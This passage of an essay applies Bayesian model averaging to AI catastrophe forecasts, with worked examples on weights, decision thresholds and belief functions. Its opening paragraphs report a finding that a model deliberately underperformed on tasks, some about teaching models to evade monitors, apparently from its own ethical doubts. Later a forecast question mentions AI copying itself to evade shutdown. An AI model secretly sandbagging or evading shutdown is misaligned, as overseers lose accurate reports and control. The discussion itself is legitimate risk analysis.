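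The apparent motive fits the sceptical account better. The drop in performance was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says the model would arguably have been right to refuse many such tasks openly. Another sceptic had predicted that AI trained on human data would absorb human values, and reluctance to help models escape oversight looks more like absorbed human values than indifference to people. But OpenAI did not find the exact cause of the drop, and a system that secretly acts on its own ethical judgement is still hard to control.

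Nobody recorded a probability for this finding in advance, so both sides can now say it fits their account. The closest question on the 2023 list was about sustained deception of experts, which the researchers classed as power-seeking. A yes to that question would give a Bayes factor of 3. OpenAI's finding is a milder event, because the model gained no power and staff caught some of the behaviour. Milder events are usually more probable under both accounts, which tends to bring the Bayes factor closer to 1.

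Even a factor of 3 would leave most of the disagreement in place, as with the invented accident in the first section. If the two forecasts are 0.12% and 20%, analysts who start with prior weights of 0.1 and 0.9 on the concerned account would end with averaged risks of 5.1% and 19.3%.

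## What does averaging add when the weights come from the modeller?

If the data don't favour either model, the averaged risk depends only on the prior weights. Take the two invented catastrophe models again, and let w be the weight on High, which puts the risk this century at 20%. The rest of the weight is on Low, which puts it at 1%. The average is

$$R(w) = 0.20\,w + 0.01\,(1-w) = 0.01 + 0.19\,w$$

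The average rises linearly with the weight on High. Weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 give averages of 2.9%, 10.5% and 18.1%, so every extra 0.1 of weight adds 1.9 percentage points. Anyone who knows the two models' forecasts can also calculate the weight from the average. An average of 10%, for example, means that the analyst put a weight of 0.47 on High. The average contains no information about AI beyond the two forecasts and the analyst's opinion of them.

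With three or more models, many different sets of weights give the same average, so a reader can't work out the analyst's opinion of each model from the average. Publishing only the average therefore gives readers less information than publishing only the weights.

### The case against using these estimates

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this objection furthest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory, or a good record of personal judgement. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts varies with asteroid size. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people will develop and govern AI.

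That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of such numbers, because reasonable people can reject them.

They also argue that we can't tell from track records who overestimates small risks. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. But this assumes the two answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true probability below 1%,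 roughly 1,000 are enough. So we could detect the habit in principle, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions about events that resemble an AI catastrophe.

The objection is right about the averaged number. If the weights are guesses, averaging doesn't turn them into evidence. But a government that does nothing also relies on a view of the risk, and averaging has some uses that don't require accurate weights.

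### A limit on how badly the average can predict

One use is protection against picking a model that turns out to predict badly. A common measure of predictive error is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. Let w_k be the prior weight on model k. The probability that the average gives to a whole series of observations y is a sum that includes model k's share, and none of the other terms can be negative:

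$$p(y) = \sum_{j} w_j\, p(y \mid M_j) \;\geq\; w_k\, p(y \mid M_k)$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln p(y) \;\leq\; -\ln p(y \mid M_k) + \ln\frac{1}{w_k}$$

If the analyst updates the weights after each observation, the probabilities that the averaged forecasts give to the successive observations multiply to p(y). The average's total log loss is therefore −ln p(y), which exceeds the total for any listed model k by at most ln(1/w_k), where w_k is that model's prior weight. This limit is 0.7 for a prior weight of 0.5, 2.3 for 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01, and it doesn't grow with the number of observations.

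Suppose one model puts the yearly chance of some AI accident at 1%, another puts it at 50%, and the accident then happens ten years in a row. An analyst who used only the first model would have a total log loss of 46, and one who used only the second would have 6.9. An analyst who started with equal weights and updated them would end with 7.6, almost as good as picking the better model at the start.

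The proof doesn't assume that the true model is on the list or that the prior weights are accurate. However, it compares the average only with the listed models, so if all of them predict badly, the average may too. The proof also assumes that the analyst updates the weights. An analyst who keeps them fixed could lose up to ln(1/w_k) on every observation.

The limit offers much less protection when forecasting the catastrophe itself, because there is only one forecast to score. A weight of 0.1 on High guarantees only that the average gives the catastrophe at least a tenth of the probability that High did. The limit is more useful for the accidents and advances that come before the catastrophe, provided that the models disagree about them.

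### Floors and thresholds

The same inequality sets a minimum for the averaged risk. An analyst who gives High a weight of 0.1 must put the averaged risk at 2% or more, even if the risk is zero under every other model. An analyst who puts the averaged risk at 0.1% can give High a weight of at most 0.005, and so must be at least 99.5% sure that High is wrong.

This is a useful check on low estimates. The median sceptic in the 2023 forecasting study put the risk at 0.12%, so they can give a weight of at most 0.6% to any model in which the risk is 20%. Someone may have good reasons to be that confident, but many people who call a risk tiny probably haven't noticed how confident they need to be. The limit on high estimates is looser. A weight of 0.5 on Low still allows an averaged risk of up to 50.5%, if the rest is on a model in which catastrophe is certain.

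Anyone can invent a model in which catastrophe is certain, but the floor doesn't stop an analyst from giving it almost no weight. The same reasoning applies to the dangers of acting. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and an analyst who gives that view some weight has to count it against restrictions.

Averaging also shows how much the disagreement about weights matters for a particular decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 50. It is worth taking if the risk is above 1/50, or 2%. More generally, if an action is worthwhile above a risk of t, the weight on High at which the decision changes is

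$$w^{*} = \frac{t - 0.01}{0.19}$$

For t = 2%, w* is about 0.053. The three analysts with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 disagree sixfold about the risk, but all of them should take this precaution. The next table gives the result for other thresholds:

| Action is worthwhile above a risk of | Weight on High needed | Which of the three analysts would act |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | None | All three |
| 2% | 0.053 | All three |
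| 5% | 0.21 | Those with 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 10% | 0.47 | Those with 0.5 and 0.9 |
| 15% | 0.74 | The one with 0.9 |
| 25% | No weight is enough | None |

Some arguments about AI use a very low threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues for urgent research and precautions if there is even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive. The 1% is the chance of developing the technology, so the implied threshold for the catastrophe itself is lower. With a threshold below 1%, acting is warranted under both Low and High, so the weights don't affect the decision.

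That position is reasonable for cheap measures such as research. Expensive measures require a higher probability of catastrophe to justify them, and whether the estimate is high enough depends on the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that because billions of lives are at stake, even a 1% estimate can seem to justify drastic steps such as halting AI development. Their warning applies to anyone who counts the lives at stake but ignores the costs of the measure.

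The calculation so far assumes that the precaution always works. If it removes only half the risk under both models, the threshold doubles to 4% and the weight needed triples to 0.16. A precaution might also work better under one model than the other. Suppose it removes half the risk under Low but only a tenth under High, where the danger is harder to control. It cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points under Low and 2 under High, so the analyst should average these reductions instead of the risks. In a comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, a reader makes a similar point, that policymakers need to know what a measure would change and can't learn this from a probability of catastrophe.

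### When averaging leads to better decisions

Draper's objection to picking the most probable model and ignoring the rest applies to decisions as well as forecasts. An analyst who puts a weight of 0.1 on High and uses only the more probable model would pick Low, estimate the risk at 1% and decline the precaution with the 2% threshold. Under the analyst's own weights, the average risk is 2.9%, so the expected loss from declining is 50 × 0.029 = 1.45 units, compared with a loss of 1 unit from taking the precaution.

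Kaptein compares averaging with picking a single model for rival accounts of cause and effect, such as the two explanations of the job training survey. He argues that averaging improves decisions if the analyst is seriously unsure which model is right, the models recommend clearly different actions, and the loss depends strongly on which action the analyst takes. If one model has nearly all the weight, or both recommend nearly the same action, averaging and picking lead to almost the same choice.

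These conditions hold exactly for a standard kind of loss, which grows with the square of the distance from the best action. Let Δ be the gap between the two recommended actions, m the smaller of the two weights, and κ the rate at which the loss curves upwards. The expected gain from averaging is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, m^2 \Delta^2$$

Kaptein gives a more general lower limit on the gain, but it is wrong as stated. Suppose the action a is a number between 0 and 1, with loss 1 − a under the first model and a under the second. Averaging and picking a single model then both choose whichever extreme suits the more probable model, so the gain is zero, but Kaptein's formula gives a positive value. For an all-or-nothing decision, averaging helps only if it changes the choice, as it did with the precaution.

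Kaptein also ran 6,400 simulations, in which averaging reduced the mean loss by 0.103 compared with picking a model. The size of this gain is hard to interpret because Kaptein counts the cost of an intervention twice, once when defining the best action and again when scoring actions. At the higher of the two simulated costs, an action 80% as large as the supposedly best one scores better. Averaging can therefore score better than picking a model even when the analyst picks the right one.

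Analysts should average each option's loss across the models, rather than average the actions that are best under each model. Kaptein describes a case where the best actions under two models are strong and in opposite directions, and averaging them produces an action near zero, which fails under both. Comparing the options' average losses would rule out that compromise. If a long pause in AI development is best under High and no pause is best under Low, a pause of half the length might have most of the drawbacks of the long pause and hardly any of the benefits.

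Kaptein's proof that averaging is the best rule assumes that the analyst's prior weights match the process that determines which model is true. Nobody can check this assumption for AI catastrophe. Without the assumption, averaging gives the best decision according to the analyst's own opinions, which is useful but doesn't make those opinions accurate.

### Deciding what to find out next

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends keeping several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. It cites climate science and epidemiology, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging to combine forecasts. Those researchers can score their models against many past seasons and outbreaks, but AI risk modellers have no comparable record. Averaging can still quantify how much the models disagree, which the report argues is informative in itself because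 it shows which assumptions matter most.

Suppose that the risk under High depends on how well people defend themselves, and is 10% with good defences and 30% with poor ones. If the two are equally likely, High's forecast is still 20%. Uncertainty about the risk then has two parts. One is the spread within each model, averaged over the models, and the other is the spread between the models' forecasts:

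$$\text{Var} = \sum_k w_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k w_k (\mu_k - \bar{\mu})^2$$

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the risk under model k, and μ̄ is the overall average. With equal weights, the first part is 0.0050 and the second is 0.0090, so 64% of the variance comes from not knowing which model is right. Research that separates the models would then be more useful than research on defences. With a weight of 0.9 on High, the share falls to 27%, and research on defences would be more useful. The split therefore depends on the analyst's weights, but it shows what follows from them.

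Averaging can also rank possible observations before anyone makes them. The expected information from an observation x is the average divergence between each model's prediction and the combined prediction:

$$I = \sum_k w_k\, D\big(p_k(x) \,\|\, \bar{p}(x)\big)$$

Measured in bits, this is 0 if the models make the same prediction and 1 if the observation is certain to settle a choice between two equally weighted models. For the invented accident, which has a probability of 0.2 under Low and 0.6 under High, it is about 0.12 bits.

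With equal weights on the two accounts and the median forecasts from the 2023 study, the formula gives 0.40 bits for whether the US government will require testing of AI systems. It gives 0.21 bits for economic growth above 15%, 0.11 for AI copying itself and evading shutdown, and 0.02 for sustained deception of experts. The order stays the same if the weight on the concerned account is 0.1 or 0.9, so analysts who disagree strongly about the risk could agree on which of these questions to follow.

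But a high score doesn't show that the models disagree for reasons connected to the catastrophe. The top-ranked question is mainly about American politics, so an analyst interested in dangerous AI should set it aside. Of the other two questions with deadlines around 2030, the one about AI copying itself is worth far more than the one about deception.

### Conflicting experts inside one model

Many estimates of AI catastrophe use a single model with disputed inputs. Carlsmith's argument, for example, multiplies the probabilities of six premises, and people who accept the list of premises still give them very different probabilities. Modellers have built interactive versions that include several experts' answers and broader arguments from history, and let the user decide how much weight each one gets. These tools help users see which premises matter most, but the result still depends on the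 user's weights, and it can depend just as much on the method of combining the answers.

Take an invented model with four premises, all of which must be true for a catastrophe to happen. One expert gives each premise a probability of 0.2 and the other gives each 0.9. Three ways of combining their answers give very different results:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Multiply each expert's four probabilities, then average the two results | 33% |
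| Average the experts on each premise, then multiply | 9.2% |
| Take each premise from either expert at random, multiply, and report the median result | 3.2% |

The first method is Bayesian model averaging with equal weights, because it treats each expert's whole view as a rival model. The second method assumes that an expert who is right about one premise is no more likely to be right about the next. That seems doubtful if the experts disagree because one of them generally expects AI to be more powerful or harder to control. In that case, someone who learns that an expert was wrong about one premise should trust that expert less on the others.

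Some forecasters have used versions of the third method to argue that AI catastrophe is less likely than in survey estimates. There are 16 ways to mix the two experts' answers, and the probability of catastrophe is the mean of the 16 results, which is 9.2%. It would also be 9.2% if both experts had given every premise exactly 0.55, so the uncertainty hasn't lowered it. The median is below 5% because 11 of the 16 results are, and reporting it can make it seem that people probably live in a low-risk world.

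It also depends on the assumption that several things must all go wrong. If the four premises were instead conditions for survival, and the experts gave the same numbers, the median chance of survival would be 3.2%, so the median risk would be about 97%. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore lowers the median risk if the premises are conditions for catastrophe, and raises it if they are conditions for survival.

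A modeller who isn't sure which list is better can treat the two as rival models and average them. The mean risks are 9.2% and 91%, so equal weights give 50%, and moving 0.1 of weight from one list to the other changes the estimate by about 8 percentage points. Averaging shows that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of list, which an analysis based on only one list would hide, but it doesn't settle which list is right.

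*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* cautions that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure and overestimate the chance of another. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't correct this if they have all read the same news.

### Reporting a range

An analyst who can't defend any single set of weights can report the results for a range of them. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the general method, which replaces the single prior over the models with a set of priors, called a *credal set*. The analyst updates every prior in the set on the same data and reports all the results. If the weight on High can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, the averaged risk ranges from 2.9% to 18.1%. People who favour this method are largely motivated by dissatisfaction with equal weights and similar rules as ways of expressing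 ignorance.

*Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) applies this method to predicting where marmots dig burrows in an Alpine valley. When the more probable answer for a site depended on the prior weights, the method gave both answers. On those sites, ordinary Bayesian model averaging did little better than random guessing. This is good evidence that sensitivity to the prior weights can be a sign of an unreliable prediction.

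The analyst still has to choose the limits of the range. Allowing every weight from 0 to 1 prevents learning, even though it might seem the most neutral choice. A prior weight of exactly 0 or 1 never changes, and even without those two extremes, some weights are always so close to 0 or 1 that any finite amount of evidence would barely move them. The range for Low and High would then stay at 1% to 20% unless the analyst observed something that one of the models rules out. A range of weights from 0.1 to 0.9 does respond to evidence, but only because the analyst has excluded the most extreme opinions.

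A more practical objection is that a wide range may not help anyone decide what to do. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014), a philosophical paper that uses sets of probabilities to represent ignorance in cosmology, lists several decision rules. A strict rule chooses an option only if its worst expected result across the set beats the other option's best. A looser one requires the option to be best under every probability distribution in the set. The loosest allows any option that is best under at least one distribution.

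All three rules select the precaution when it costs 1 unit, because doing nothing has a higher expected cost, from 1.45 to 9.05, across weights from 0.1 to 0.9. When the precaution costs 5 units, the two stricter rules select neither option and the loosest allows both.

One reply is that this result is correct, because the evidence doesn't settle the matter and a single number would hide that. But a government still has to choose. It could break the tie by picking the option with the lower worst-case cost, or the one whose largest *regret* is smaller, where regret is how much worse an option might turn out to be than the alternative. If the precaution costs 5 units, both rules favour it. At 5.5, the worst-case rule still favours it (5.5 against 9.05), but the regret rule opposes it, because the largest regret is 4.05 from acting and 3.55 from doing nothing. Choosing a rule is therefore as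 much a matter of judgement as choosing the weights, but it is a judgement about how cautious to be, and elected politicians are better placed than modellers to make it.

Narayanan and Kapoor instead want governments to adopt policies that suit many possible estimates of the risk and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Such policies are easy to support, and under the first part of this rule it doesn't matter who is right about the weights. The second part, however, isn't neutral between estimates. A government that applied it would reject the 1-unit precaution if its only benefit was preventing a catastrophe, even though all three analysts support it. In the comments, a reader asks whether policies shouldn't also have to be helpful if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof. That is a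 serious argument for setting a high threshold for restrictions, but it is a political argument and doesn't show that the risk is low.

A range is most useful when reported with the weight at which the decision changes, like the threshold that Giacomini and colleagues reported for monetary policy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* recommends that analysts working on major decisions about AI use the upper levels of the engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell's scale, which give decision-makers a fuller account of the uncertainty. For the 5-unit precaution, an analyst could report that the risk is between 2.9% and 18.1%, and that the precaution is worthwhile for anyone who puts a weight above 0.47 on High.

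### Belief and plausibility

Another proposal, from Lohn (2026) in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, is to ask for two measures in addition to probabilities. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and *plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't. The gap between them represents ignorance.

Lohn's example is a six-sided die with three sides that nobody has seen. Of the other three, one has a star and two are blank. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might also all have stars. Someone who judged only by the visible sides would put the probability at 1/3.

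A single probability can represent very different states of knowledge. If it is the evidence for catastrophe divided by all the evidence, an expert who says 25% might have strong evidence on both sides (0.25 for, 0.75 against) or almost none (0.001 for, 0.003 against, and 0.996 ignorance). Lohn shows that two groups whose probabilities were 0.1% and 25% could in principle have the same belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagree only about how strong the evidence against it is.

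Lohn's conversion from evidence to probability is itself a choice. It leaves out the unknown part. Dividing it equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 49.9%. Lohn mentions that ignorance amounts to a prior of 0.5, but the conversion formula doesn't use that prior.

In model averaging, belief functions let an analyst reserve weight for models nobody has thought of, without saying what those models predict. Draper saw no way to do this with ordinary probabilities, because the analyst would have to specify those predictions. If an analyst puts 0.45 on Low, 0.45 on High and 0.1 on "something else", the listed models give catastrophe a belief of 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.45 × 0.20, or 9.45%. The reserved weight might all go to catastrophe too, so the plausibility is 19.45%. The analyst still has to decide how much weight to reserve.

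Combining experts' estimates is harder. Lohn takes two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and combines their estimates in several ways. Dempster's rule discards the part where the experts contradict each other and rescales the rest. Yager's rule counts the contradiction as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling is closer to an average and suits experts who have assessed the same evidence.

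| What the rest of each expert's confidence means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
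| Evidence against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Depending on the rule, the same two opinions give a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the variety of rules and results is an important shortcoming, and that experts may find belief and plausibility no easier to estimate than probability.

The second row also contains a hidden prior. Dempster's rule gives 4% there, the same as Bayes' theorem if both experts started from 50% and then each found independent evidence against catastrophe. If they had both started from 1% instead, their estimates of 15% and 20% would reflect independent evidence *for* catastrophe, and combining that evidence would give 81%. Anyone who uses the rule without asking where the experts started has in effect chosen a prior of 50%.

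Lohn's simplest and perhaps most useful suggestion is that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against. Policymakers could then tell whether two experts disagree about the danger or about how much anyone knows.

The resulting numbers are less helpful for choosing a policy. For the expert with almost no evidence, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%, a range that includes every threshold in the earlier table. Lohn suggests that high plausibility might motivate stronger action on AI. But plausibility is high for any event that people know little about, so a government can't use it alone to decide which dangers to prepare for.
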